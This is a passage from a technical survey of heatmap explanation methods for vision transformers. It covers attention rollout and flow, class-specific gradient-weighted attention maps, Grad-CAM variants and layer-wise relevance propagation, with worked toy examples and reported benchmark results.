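Last-layer attention gives patch b a weight of 0.6 and patch a 0.2. Rollout gives patch a 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.39 and patch b 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.25. The remaining 0.36 goes to the class token's initial content. Rollout ranks patch a higher because the class token attended mostly to a in layer 1, and because b's token already contained a good deal of a's content when the class token attended to it.

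### Attention flow

Attention flow treats the same shares as the capacities of pipes. A patch's score is the maximum flow between it and the class token at the top, which is the most the network can carry without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A route is now limited by its smallest share. In the example, patch a gets 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.7 and patch b gets 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5. The scores don't sum to one because each is computed separately, with every pipe's full capacity available. With more layers, routes share pipes, so their limits no longer add up and finding the maximum takes a dedicated algorithm.

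People rarely use flow on images because that algorithm is slow. According to Abnar and Zuidema, for d layers and n tokens, rollout takes on the order of dn² operations and flow takes on the order of d²n⁴. For ViT-Base, with 12 layers and 197 tokens, that is about 470,000 operations for rollout and 217 billion for flow, ignoring constant factors. The image experiments in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* included rollout but left out flow because it was too slow.

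Flow's theoretical attraction is that, within a layer, the flows are Shapley values, a standard way to divide a joint result fairly among those who produced it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) proved this in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, and also proved that raw attention weights are not Shapley values, except in a degenerate case. But the result being divided is flow through the attention graph, which contains no class score.

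The original evidence for both methods comes from text. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They then replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for last-layer attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, but the first layer's raw attention also reached 0.69. Correlations with input gradients were similarly close, at 0.53 for the first layer and 0.54 for full rollout. The first layer attends to tokens that have not yet been mixed, so on this task most of the benefit may come from reaching those tokens and little from tracing attention through the layers in between. On a sentiment classifier, all correlations with gradients were poor (0.09 for last-layer attention, 0.13 for rollout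 and 0.14 for flow).

### What rollout leaves out

Halving gives the skip connection and the attention output equal shares in every layer, regardless of how much each adds to the token. This equal split can affect the ranking of patches. If the skip path in the example had a 90% share in layer 1 and 50% in layer 2, patch a would score 0.16 and patch b 0.29, so b would again rank above a. Abnar and Zuidema warn that the method rests on many simplifying assumptions.

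Repeated averaging also flattens the map. Each multiplication replaces a token's row with a weighted average of the rows from the layer below, so the rows grow more alike with depth. On ViT-Base, Nishankar and colleagues found that rollout produced nearly flat maps and was the most stable of the 13 methods they tested. The brightest point fell inside a box around the object in 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random point. Stretching each map to run from 0 to 1 is common practice, and it can make a nearly flat map look as sharp as a peaked one. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) stretches its rollout maps this way. It uses rollout rather than last-layer attention because rollout follows information through all the layers.

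Averaging the heads dilutes any head that concentrates on one place. If one head of 12 puts 0.9 of its weight on a patch and the others spread theirs evenly over 197 tokens, the patch's average weight is 0.08. Several recent versions therefore give some heads more weight than others. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) maps what the image encoder of Google's Gemma 3 attends to by averaging only the most concentrated heads in the last few layers. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) weights heads by how strongly they attend to image tokens. Neither rule depends on whether the chosen heads affect the output.

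Like a single attention weight, rollout ignores the value vectors, and each layer's multiplication passes the resulting error on to the next. Rollout also omits the MLPs, which matters just as much. An MLP can turn a patch's token into a high-norm outlier that no longer represents the patch, but rollout carries at least half of the token's previous attribution through the layer and so still attributes the token to that patch.

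Finally, rollout's map is still the same for every class, and it can give patches only positive scores. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) defends using rollout on a collection of bird photographs because each contains a single labelled object. This is reasonable for checking whether the model attends to the bird, but rollout doesn't help identify which markings made the model choose one species over a similar one.

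### Windowed and linear attention

Rollout requires a matrix from every layer with a row and a column for every token, the same tokens throughout, and a class token whose row can serve as the map. Swin has none of these. It divides the grid into square windows, and tokens attend only within their own window. Alternate layers shift the windows by half their width, as *Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes, so that information can cross the borders. Swin also merges neighbouring tokens between stages, and at the end it averages the remaining tokens instead of using a class token. One could assemble the windows' attention matrices into a larger matrix with zeros elsewhere and add rules for merging and averaging, but that would be a new method with its own assumptions.

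Linear attention poses a different problem because the layer never forms an attention matrix. It replaces the softmax with a function φ applied separately to queries and keys, so the layer can compute φ(K)ᵀV first and then multiply φ(Q) by the result. The product φ(K)ᵀV has no token-to-token entries. Multiplying φ(Q) by φ(K)ᵀ would recover an attention matrix, much as Ali and colleagues reconstructed one for Mamba. Nishankar and colleagues left rollout undefined for six of the seven transformers in their benchmark, so their rollout results cover only ViT-Base.

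### The industrial-inspection audit

The most direct test of whether the extra layers help uses factory images. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) asked whether an explanation is more faithful when it is computed from the operations the model uses to produce its output. Their main data were wafer maps, 64-pixel grids that show which chips on a silicon wafer failed, sorted into nine defect patterns. They trained a small ViT with 4-pixel patches and 12 layers from scratch three times, and ran a deletion test on 198 maps per run. They zeroed the highest-ranked pixels in 20 steps and tracked the probability of the predicted class. A smaller area under that probability curve indicates a more faithful explanation.

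They repeated part of the test on MVTec AD, a set of product photographs, with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to tell defective items from good ones.

| Order of removal, same ViT | Wafer maps | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | not reported |
| Random | 0.480 | not reported |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |

On wafer maps, rollout clearly beat last-layer attention, and Grad-CAM did no better than chance. RISE, which records the model's output for 4,000 randomly masked copies of the image, did much better than rollout, so rollout missed much of what the model used. The results for Grad-CAM, random order and RISE come from a single training run, in which rollout scored 0.221.

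Jia and colleagues divided rollout's advantage into two parts. Moving from Grad-CAM to last-layer attention changes the source of the map from gradients to attention weights and lowers the area by 0.125. Moving from one layer of attention to all 12 adds depth and lowers it by another 0.156. They report these reductions as 42% and 52% of a total gap of about 0.30, but that is the gap between rollout on the ViT and Grad-CAM on two convolutional networks. Within the ViT, the gap is 0.281 and the shares are 44% and 56%. If the three scores for last-layer attention follow the order in which the paper lists the runs, the only run with all three maps gives 0.152 for source and 0.119 for depth. This reverses the shares, so although both steps helped, it is unclear from these data which helped more.

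The audit also compared the ViT explained by rollout with three models explained by Grad-CAM: Swin and the two convolutional networks. On wafer maps, the ViT with rollout had the smallest area, 0.211 against 0.432 to 0.525. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, the ViT's area in one run rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and one of the convolutional networks had the smallest area, 0.559. Pixels outside the wafer have the value zero in these images, so zeroing a pixel removes a failed chip, while blurring can leave a trace of it.

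On MVTec AD, the ranking reversed even with zeroed pixels. The ViT with rollout had the worst deletion score, 0.770, while the other models scored between 0.413 and 0.671. Despite this, its rollout maps overlapped best with the outlines of the real defects (0.244, against 0.102 to 0.141 for the other models' maps). Within the ViT, rollout still beat last-layer attention, so combining layers helped on both datasets.

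Jia and colleagues suggest that attention learned on ImageNet may fit the fine-tuned decision poorly, and note that this ViT was less accurate than the other models. The test may also have contributed to the failure, because all 200 test images showed defective items and a blanked-out region may itself look like a defect. That would keep the score for "defective" high whichever regions were removed. Because each model was trained only once, the MVTec result is weak evidence about why rollout failed on this task, but it is a reason to test rollout separately on each task.

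### Using only the later layers

Rollout can work better when it leaves out the early layers. In *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*, Im, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how a small device could send a server only the patches needed to classify an image. A small ViT, DeiT-Tiny, ranked the patches, and a much larger model classified the image from the top 60, 80 or 100 of the 196. Rollout over layers 7 to 12 chose better patches than either last-layer attention or rollout over all 12 layers. The class token's attention looked like noise in the early layers, settled on the object in the middle layers, and drifted to the background in the last layers. Full rollout therefore includes the early noise, while last-layer attention is taken after the drift to the background.

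For DeiT-Small the best range began at layer 5, so the cut-off has to be found for each model. Starting at layer 7 also brings back the problem rollout was meant to solve, because it treats tokens that six layers have already mixed as if they were still single patches. The test measures which patches help a second, larger model, which may not be the ones DeiT-Tiny relied on. The audit compared only a single layer with all 12, so a range in between might do better than either.

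### Filtering out weak attention

Ayyar and colleagues tried to address both the head averaging and the noise. Their method, RFEM, computes a separate rollout for each head number, multiplying the attention matrices of head 1 across all layers, then those of head 2, and so on. In each rollout, it sets entries of at least μ + Kσ to 1 and the rest to 0, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that rollout's entries. It then sums the filtered maps, weighting each by the largest entry it had before filtering. This prevents a head with a nearly uniform map from obscuring one with a clear peak.

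Computing a separate product for each head has a weak basis. Head 3 in one layer has no special link to head 3 in the next, because the numbering is arbitrary and each layer mixes the outputs of all its heads. Abnar and Zuidema had warned against treating heads as separate for this reason. To study one head, they combined its weights with the head-averaged weights of all the layers below.

The gains from filtering were small. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the deletion area fell from 0.345 with rollout to 0.323 with RFEM, and on SALICON, a set of scenes with several objects, it fell from 0.324 to 0.323. On 5,000 ImageNet images, Ayyar and colleagues scored each method by the area for removing the least relevant pixels first minus the area for removing the most relevant first. RFEM scored 8.05, which was better than rollout but below the 8.69 of AttnLRP, a method that traces the class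 score backward through the network. RFEM was faster than AttnLRP, taking 0.012 seconds per image against 0.09, and nearly as fast as rollout, which took 0.011. Its threshold needs tuning, and K between 0.5 and 1 generally worked best on the building photographs.

A second version multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen class's score before combining the layers. It lowered the deletion area on the building photographs from 0.323 to 0.282, nearly twice the improvement from filtering alone.

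## Making an attention map specific to one class

In a photograph of a cat next to a dog, most of the evidence for "cat" lies in a different place from the evidence for "dog", so explaining both class scores takes two maps. Attention weights and rollout produce only one. To get a map for each class, several methods run a backward pass from the chosen class score to the attention matrices.

The backward pass computes a gradient for each attention weight, which is the rate at which the class score would change if that weight rose slightly and the others stayed the same. The same weight has different gradients for the "cat" and "dog" scores. In a model with one attention layer and a linear classifier, a patch's gradient equals its class effect, which is what the patch would add to the score if it had all the attention. Multiplying the weight by the gradient then gives the patch's contribution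 to the score.

Suppose such a model has two heads, and the image has one cat patch and one dog patch:

| | Cat patch | Dog patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, head 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Attention weight, head 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Gradient of "cat", head 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient of "cat", head 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient of "dog", head 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient of "dog", head 2 | −1 | 2 |

The cat and dog patches have average attention weights of 0.55 and 0.45, so a plain attention map barely separates the animals. For the class "cat", multiplying each head's weights by their gradients gives 1.6 and 0.3 for the cat patch, and −0.2 and −0.7 for the dog patch. Setting the negative products to zero and averaging over the two heads leaves 0.95 for the cat patch and 0 for the dog patch. The same steps for "dog" give 0 for the cat patch and 0.8 for the dog patch.

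### From one layer to the whole network

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* extended this idea to all layers of a ViT. Its method has five steps:

1. Compute the relevance of every attention weight, which is the part of the class score that a backward pass with special rules assigns to it, and multiply it by the weight's gradient.
2. Set negative products to zero.
3. Average over the heads.
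4. Add the identity matrix for the skip connection.
5. Multiply the matrices of all layers, and use the class token's row, without its own entry, as the map.

In symbols, with ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication and ⁺ for setting negative values to zero:

Ãₗ = I + meanₕ (∇Aₗ ⊙ Rₗ)⁺,  C = Ã_L · … · Ã₂ · Ã₁

This method is rollout with matrices that depend on the class. On ViT-Base, masking the most relevant pixels first gave an area of 17.0, compared with 20.1 for rollout and 24.0 for last-layer attention (lower is better). Masking the least relevant first gave 54.2, compared with 53.1 and 45.6 (higher is better). Replacing the gradient with the plain attention weight gave 18.2 and 52.9, so the gradient improved each area by only about one point. But most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so this test does little to measure how well the maps separate classes. For images with two objects,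 the only evidence is example pictures, in which the map moved to the other object when the class changed.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, then dropped the relevance and used the attention weight itself:

Āₗ = meanₕ (∇Aₗ ⊙ Aₗ)⁺,  R ← R + ĀₗR

R starts as the identity matrix, and the update runs from the first layer to the last. The areas were almost the same as before, at 17.3 and 54.6, so Chefer and colleagues concluded that relevance propagation was unnecessary. The simpler version is much easier to use because it needs only the attention matrices and their gradients, while relevance propagation needs custom code for every type of layer.

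Neither version rescales its matrices, so the map depends on the scale of the class scores. Suppose patch a adds 0.1 directly to the class token's row, and patch b reaches the class token only through another token, with factors of 0.2 and 0.3. Patch b then scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and ranks below a. Multiplying all class scores by 10 doesn't change any predicted class, but it multiplies every gradient by 10. Patch a now scores 1 and patch b scores 2 × 3 = 6, so b ranks above a.

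Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, avoid this problem by adding layers instead of multiplying them. They apply the classifier to the average token after each layer l, which gives that layer its own class score sₗ, and compute

Eₗ = mean over heads and rows of (∂sₗ/∂Aₗ)⁺

LeGrad's map averages Eₗ over the layers and excludes the class token's entry. LeGrad leaves out the attention weight, so in a linear model, a patch with a gradient of 2 is equally bright whether its attention weight is 0.9 or 0.01. The map therefore shows where more attention would raise the score, which can differ from where the current score came from.

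LeGrad nevertheless did better in the deletion test. On an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16, it scored 15.2 when the most relevant pixels were masked first, where lower is better, against 17.3 for Chefer and colleagues' simpler method. Both scored 54.7 when the least relevant pixels were masked first. LeGrad was also faster, processing 96 images per second against 21. Bousselham and colleagues attribute its cleaner maps to how it treats background tokens that receive large attention weights for any class. These tokens have small gradients, so they fade from LeGrad's map but remain in maps that multiply by attention.

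The gap was much wider on OpenImages photographs, where LeGrad reached an mIoU of 48.4 with OpenCLIP and the simpler Chefer method reached 5.9. That test rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and counts everything above 0.5 as object, so a few very bright background patches can push the whole object below the cut-off. With SigLIP, another image-text model, every method, including LeGrad, highlighted the same background regions for any prompt, so Bousselham and colleagues had to blank the regions that scored above 0.8 for the empty prompt "a photo of".

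### Evidence against a class

Setting negative products to zero makes a zebra that lowers the "elephant" score look the same as an empty patch of sky. It also stops heads from cancelling each other. If a patch contributes +0.6 through one head and −0.6 through another, its total is zero, but its average is 0.3 after the negative value is set to zero. A patch that contributes +0.2 through both heads has an average of only 0.2, although its total is 0.4.

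BiCAM, which Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, introduced, keeps the signs:

M = Σₗ Σₕ αₗₕ ⊙ (Vₗₕ · wₗₕ)

Here α holds the class token's attention weights in one head, V holds the patches' values, and w is the gradient of the class score with respect to the class token's output from that head. Since V · w is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, BiCAM again multiplies attention by gradient. It uses only the class token's row of the attention matrix and sums over the last eight of 12 layers, so it doesn't trace mixing between patches. It also halves the scores before the softmax that produces α, which spreads the attention more evenly.

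Su and Luo compared BiCAM with AGCAM, the method from *Attention Guided CAM* (2024), which combines attention scores with gradients but keeps only positive evidence. They blanked the 196 patches one at a time and defined faithfulness as the area under the curve when the least important patches were blanked first, minus the area when the most important were blanked first.

| | BiCAM | AGCAM | Relevance times gradient | Rollout |
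|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, least important first | 0.548 | 0.530 | 0.514 | 0.474 |
| ImageNet, most important first | 0.165 | 0.161 | 0.174 | 0.205 |
| ImageNet, faithfulness | 0.382 | 0.369 | 0.340 | 0.269 |
| VOC, two classes, faithfulness | 0.463 | 0.427 | 0.403 | 0.148 |

BiCAM's advantage over AGCAM on ImageNet comes entirely from the test that removes the least important patches first, where negative scores for rival objects should help. AGCAM was slightly better when the most important patches were removed first. On VOC photographs with two classes, where a rival object is always present, BiCAM was better in both orders and its advantage was larger.

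The negative regions matched rival objects less well than the positive regions matched the chosen object. On VOC, the overlap (intersection over union) was 0.26 for negative regions and 0.37 for positive ones. On COCO, another set of photographs with several objects, it was 0.11 and 0.30. Su and Luo chose their settings to improve overlap with objects. Dividing the attention scores by 3 instead of 2 raised faithfulness on VOC from 0.463 to 0.490 but lowered the overlap from 0.37 to 0.21.

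Keeping negative values does not help every method. When Bousselham and colleagues kept negative gradients in LeGrad, both areas for ViT-L/14 got worse, one rising from 15.2 to 16.8 and the other falling from 54.5 to 52.0. The signs are also less meaningful than they look. Attention weights sum to one, so adding the same vector to every value vector and subtracting it from the layer's output leaves the model's predictions unchanged. This could turn class effects of +0.5 and −0.5 into +1.5 and +0.5. A patch can therefore count against a class in one model but not in another, even when the two models make the same predictions on every image.

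### Grad-CAM and its many versions

Grad-CAM is an older method designed for convolutional networks, whose layers output a stack of two-dimensional feature maps. It averages the gradient over each feature map Fₖ to get a weight wₖ, and then computes

map = (Σₖ wₖFₖ)⁺

A ViT has no such feature maps, so anyone applying Grad-CAM to one must choose a substitute. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six candidates in every layer, including the normalised tokens, the attention weights and the MLP's output. Grad-CAM's weights can come from the class token's gradient or the average over the patch tokens. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, which makes 144 combinations.

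Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close variant to ViTs. Only 26 justified the adaptation or cited work that did, and these used 13 different methods. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. The sample came from one search and a few publishers, but it shows that readers often can't tell from the name "Grad-CAM" how a map was made.

Averaging the gradient before multiplying gives very different scores in the cat and dog example. One version does this, treating each head's attention map as a feature map. For "cat", the average gradient is 0.5 in head 1 and 0 in head 2, so the cat patch scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the dog patch scores 0.1. Multiplying each weight by its own gradient gave 0.95 and 0. Averaging first removes the information that the dog patch counts against "cat".

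The choice of which token's gradient to use matters just as much. For example, if the last layer outputs tokens (3, 1) and (1, 2) for two patches, and the classifier gives the class token's two embedding channels weights of 1 and −1, then the class token's gradient is (1, −1), ignoring the final normalisation. This gives the patches scores of 2 and −1, or 2 and 0 after the negative value is removed. Averaging the gradient over the patch tokens instead gives zero and a blank map, because the classifier never receives those tokens. Wall and colleagues saw nearly blank maps for this reason in the last layer of a real ViT.

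They also saw maps that looked almost inverted, with the surroundings brighter than the object. This may happen because background tokens store information about the class. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports that in a supervised ViT-B/16, the patches whose features best matched the class token were mostly background. Masking up to 70% of the patches, best matches first, did not reduce accuracy, but masking the worst matches first reduced it by up to 60%.

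Bousselham and colleagues compared two versions of Grad-CAM on the same ViT-B/16 by masking the most relevant pixels first, a test in which lower scores are better. Grad-CAM scored 26.9 with the tokens of layer 8 and 33.5 with last-layer attention maps. Plain last-layer attention did better than both, scoring 24.0. Because the versions perform differently, results for "Grad-CAM" from different papers are hard to compare. Jia and colleagues found it no better than a random order on wafer maps, while Poolpol and colleagues found it better than attention on MRI scans, and the choice of version may account for some of that difference.

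### How much the map changes with the class

Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, build Grad-CAM into rollout. They stretch the patches' Grad-CAM scores to run from 0 to 1, give the class token a 1, and call the resulting list d. Each layer's matrix becomes

Tᵢⱼ = (A + I)ᵢⱼ dⱼ / Σₖ (A + I)ᵢₖ dₖ

and the product of these matrices gives the map. (Their formula also multiplies by dᵢ, but they show that this factor cancels when each row is rescaled.) The patch with the lowest Grad-CAM score always gets zero, however much attention it receives.

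Jo and colleagues also measured how much a map changes between the predicted class and the runner-up. Their printed formula for class sensitivity is 1 − ρ/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the two maps, but this would give 0.5 for identical maps. They report zeros for rollout, which fit (1 − ρ)/2 instead, so the last column uses that formula to recover the correlation.

| ViT-B | Deletion area | Class sensitivity | Implied correlation |
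|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.397 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| Relevance times gradient | 0.309 | 0.027 | 0.95 |
| LeGrad | 0.242 | 0.146 | 0.71 |
| Decision-aware propagation | 0.249 | 0.259 | 0.48 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.248 | 0.262 | 0.48 |

The maps from relevance times gradient hardly changed, although the method is designed to be class-specific. This may not be an error, because the runner-up class on ImageNet is often similar to the top class, such as another breed of terrier, and the evidence for both may be in the same part of the image. High sensitivity doesn't prove that a map is good either, since two random maps would score 0.5.

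Decision-aware propagation clearly improved on rollout, but most of the improvement seems to come from Grad-CAM. On ViT-B, decision-aware propagation and Grad-CAM had almost the same deletion area and class sensitivity. On the larger ViT-L, Grad-CAM had the better deletion area, at 0.383 against 0.398 for decision-aware propagation, and LeGrad beat both at 0.343. On the smallest model, ViT-T, decision-aware propagation did worse than rollout. Propagation did help when only the top 10% of patches remained. ViT-B then kept 63% of its original confidence, compared with 57% for Grad-CAM's choice of patches. But multiplying the finished map from ordinary rollout by d also kept 63%.

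### Gradients and removed patches

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while people often read a heatmap as showing what would happen without a patch. The two can differ even in the one-layer linear model. In the earlier example, two patches have attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and class effects of +0.1 and −2, so the class score is −0.53. Attention times gradient gives the first patch +0.07, which is exactly how much the score falls when that patch's weight is set to zero after the softmax. But excluding the patch before the softmax gives all the attention to the second patch, and the score falls by 1.47 to −2. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) tests both kinds of removal, along with blanking the pixels, zeroing the token and substituting a random patch.

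Redundant patches cause the opposite error. If two cat patches each have an attention weight of 0.5 and a class effect of 2, attention times gradient gives each of them +1. But excluding either one before the softmax moves its attention to the other, so the class score stays at 2. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair.

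A saturated class score is the hardest case. Saturation means that the model's output has flattened around the input, so small changes have no effect. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses the function

F = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Let F be the "cat" score and x the evidence from a single cat patch, with x = 2. The gradient is zero, so every method in this section gives the patch zero, whatever its attention weight. Removing the patch sets x to 0 and wipes out the whole score.

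Using the class score instead of the probability avoids saturation in the final softmax, but earlier parts of the network can saturate too. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) studies gradient estimates of the effect of replacing one internal activation with another, and finds that most of the error is a second-order term that can be computed with little compute. Correcting for that term would not help here, because the curve is flat at x = 2 and its second derivative is also zero.

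Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), handles this case by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a reference to the input. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives the patch the full score of 1. The method requires many backward passes and a choice of reference.

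Experiments on language models suggest that such errors are common. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient estimates with the measured effects of replacing activations. The two were weakly related (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were too large by about a factor of two. *AtP* (2024) found that gradients missed many important queries and keys where the attention softmax was saturated, with weights close to 0 or 1. Recomputing the softmax and multiplying the actual change in each weight by its gradient recovered many of them. The ViT methods above already use the gradient with respect to each attention weight, but they don't compute how much the weight would change if a patch were removed. As *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes, Sharkey and colleagues (2025) list whether such first-order estimates are adequate as an open problem.

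Checking a single image directly on a ViT with 196 patches takes 196 extra forward passes, each with one patch removed. This would detect the saturated cat patch but assign zero to both redundant patches.

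## Relevance that adds up to the class score in transformers

Removing patches one at a time gives zero to both of two redundant patches, so a map made this way can account for none of the class score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, prevents this by starting from the score itself. It passes the class score backward through the network and divides it among the units of each layer, so that every layer has the same total:

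Σ relevance in layer l = Σ relevance in layer l + 1 = class score

Conservation means that the relevance scores of all the patches add up to the class score. In a map that only ranks patches, the size of the scores has no meaning, so 6, 3 and 1 are equivalent to 600, 2 and 1. If the map conserves a class score of 10, scores of 6, 3 and 1 assign 60% of it to the first patch. A user can then add up the relevance of all the patches on a ship and compare it with the relevance of the water. Outside linear models, however, a patch's relevance doesn't predict how much the class score falls when someone removes that patch.

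### Dividing relevance in a linear layer

In a linear layer, each output j is a sum of contributions xᵢwᵢⱼ, where xᵢ is an input and wᵢⱼ a weight. LRP's basic rule divides the output's relevance in proportion to these contributions, and each input collects its shares from all the outputs:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

In practice, the denominator also includes a tiny constant ε to prevent division by zero, so the rule is called the ε-rule. If the layer adds a bias, part of the score goes to the bias and is not assigned to any patch.

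Suppose inputs a and b contribute 2 and 1 to output p, which has a relevance of 6. Dividing this relevance in proportion to the contributions gives 4 to a and 2 to b. The same inputs contribute 4 and −3 to output q, which has a relevance of 2. These contributions sum to 1, so a gets 4/1 × 2 = 8 and b gets −3/1 × 2 = −6. The totals are 12 for a and −4 for b, which sum to 8, the combined relevance of p and q. But although q has little relevance, its inputs receive large amounts of opposite sign because their contributions nearly cancel. Over many layers, this makes the relevance maps noisy.

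The γ-rule reduces the noise by giving extra weight to the contributions that have the same sign as the output. For q, it adds γ times each positive contribution before computing the shares:

| Rule | Input a | Input b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule | 12 | −4 | 8 |
| γ = 0.25 | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| γ very large | 6 | 2 | 8 |

All three rows conserve relevance, but input b changes from evidence against the class to evidence for it, even though the network and the image stay the same.

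### Where gradient times input loses the total

Multiplying each input by its gradient gives the same result as the ε-rule in a linear network, so it is a natural starting point for a transformer. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) treated gradient times input as a propagation rule and checked which parts of a transformer change the total relevance.

Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the image. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 6 and the result, 3, is added directly to the class score, gradient times input assigns 3 to the weight and another 3 to the value, so the total relevance is 6, twice the product's contribution to the score.

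The softmax that produces the weights can instead lose relevance. For example, four match scores of zero give four weights of 0.25, but any gradient multiplied by a score of zero is zero, so the relevance of the weights disappears. For a whole attention head, Ali and colleagues proved that the error depends on how the match scores covary with the contents of the tokens. The two usually covary because the model computes the scores from those tokens.

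LayerNorm, the normalisation step in a ViT, causes the most severe loss of relevance. It subtracts a token's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the tokens (3, 1) and (6, 2) both become (1, −1). Because scaling the input doesn't change the output, the gradient-times-input values sum to zero. In practice, a small constant in LayerNorm's denominator preserves a little of the relevance, about a millionth when the variance is 1 and the constant is 10⁻⁶. A ViT normalises its tokens just before the classifier, so almost all the relevance is lost at the first step of the backward pass. The individual values are positive and negative numbers that cancel when summed, so a heatmap of them still shows some patches as brighter than others.

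Ali and colleagues made the basic rule work for attention and LayerNorm by treating the attention weights and the normaliser as constants during the backward pass, which makes both operations linear. In code, this means stopping gradients at those two places and then computing ordinary gradient times input. The method is called conservative propagation, or CP-LRP.

They tested it on a transformer that classifies sentences from film reviews and on one that recognises handwritten digits from small image regions. The relevances now came close to summing to the output, with small errors that they attribute to biases. They also started from an empty input, added the most relevant units first and measured the area under the probability curve, where higher is better. On the film sentences, the area was 0.847 for gradient times input, 0.855 with constant attention weights, 0.907 with a constant normaliser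 in LayerNorm and 0.908 with both. The LayerNorm change alone therefore gave nearly all of the improvement.

A map can rank regions well even when its total is badly wrong. On the digits, the totals from gradient times input were almost anticorrelated with the model's output, yet the area was 0.942, compared with 0.948 after the repair and 0.324 for a random order.

### Constant attention weights or relevance through the softmax

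Treating attention weights as constants means that CP-LRP credits only the content that a token receives. The queries and keys, which determine where that content comes from, get nothing. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted to credit them as well. Their method gives half of the relevance of each product to the attention weight and half to the value. It passes the weights' half through the softmax with the rule

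Rᵢ = xᵢ (rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ rⱼ)

where xᵢ is a match score, sᵢ the resulting attention weight and rᵢ that weight's relevance. It then splits the result equally between query and key.

The one-layer model used earlier shows the difference. The class token gives two patches weights of 0.7 and 0.3, their class effects are +0.1 and −2, and the class score is −0.53. The weights have relevances of +0.035 and −0.3, which sum to −0.265. If the match scores are 0.85 and 0, the match score of patch 1 gets a relevance of 0.85 × (0.035 + 0.7 × 0.265) = 0.19, and that of patch 2 gets zero.

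| Receives relevance | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| Patch 2 | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Class token, through its query | 0 | +0.09 |
| Absorbed in the softmax | 0 | −0.45 |
| Total | −0.53 | −0.53 |

AttnLRP gives patch 1 more credit because its match with the query drew attention away from patch 2, and patch 2 lowers the score. CP-LRP ignores this effect. Both are reasonable accounts of the same computation, but CP-LRP explains only what the class token received, while AttnLRP also explains why it attended there.

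AttnLRP's total matches the class score only if it includes the −0.45 that no token receives. Achtibat and colleagues justify this remainder by noting that a softmax gives equal, non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so it contains something like a bias. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same softmax rule from plain gradient times input, so AttnLRP leaves the softmax step unchanged and records the lost relevance as a bias. Achtibat and colleagues also tested two earlier rules that force the tokens to take the remainder. On a language model, those rules produced relevances from −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵ and maps that looked like random noise, while relevances stayed between −4 and 4 with AttnLRP and CP-LRP.

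For LayerNorm, AttnLRP also keeps the normaliser constant, and an activation function inside the MLP passes all its relevance to its single input. On ViT-B/16, Achtibat and colleagues measured faithfulness as the area between the curves for removing the least relevant and the most relevant patches first:

| Method | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 |
| Rollout | 1.31 |
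| CP-LRP with the ε-rule | 2.53 |
| Attention times gradient, all layers | 2.60 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP, also with the γ-rule | 6.19 |

Passing relevance through the softmax added 0.13, while using the γ-rule in linear and convolutional layers outside attention added 3.53. The γ-rule has the weakest theoretical basis in the method, since γ has to be tuned. On language models, whose maps were much less noisy, AttnLRP used the ε-rule throughout, and its advantage over CP-LRP was larger on two of the three tasks.

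### Relevance for a patch's position

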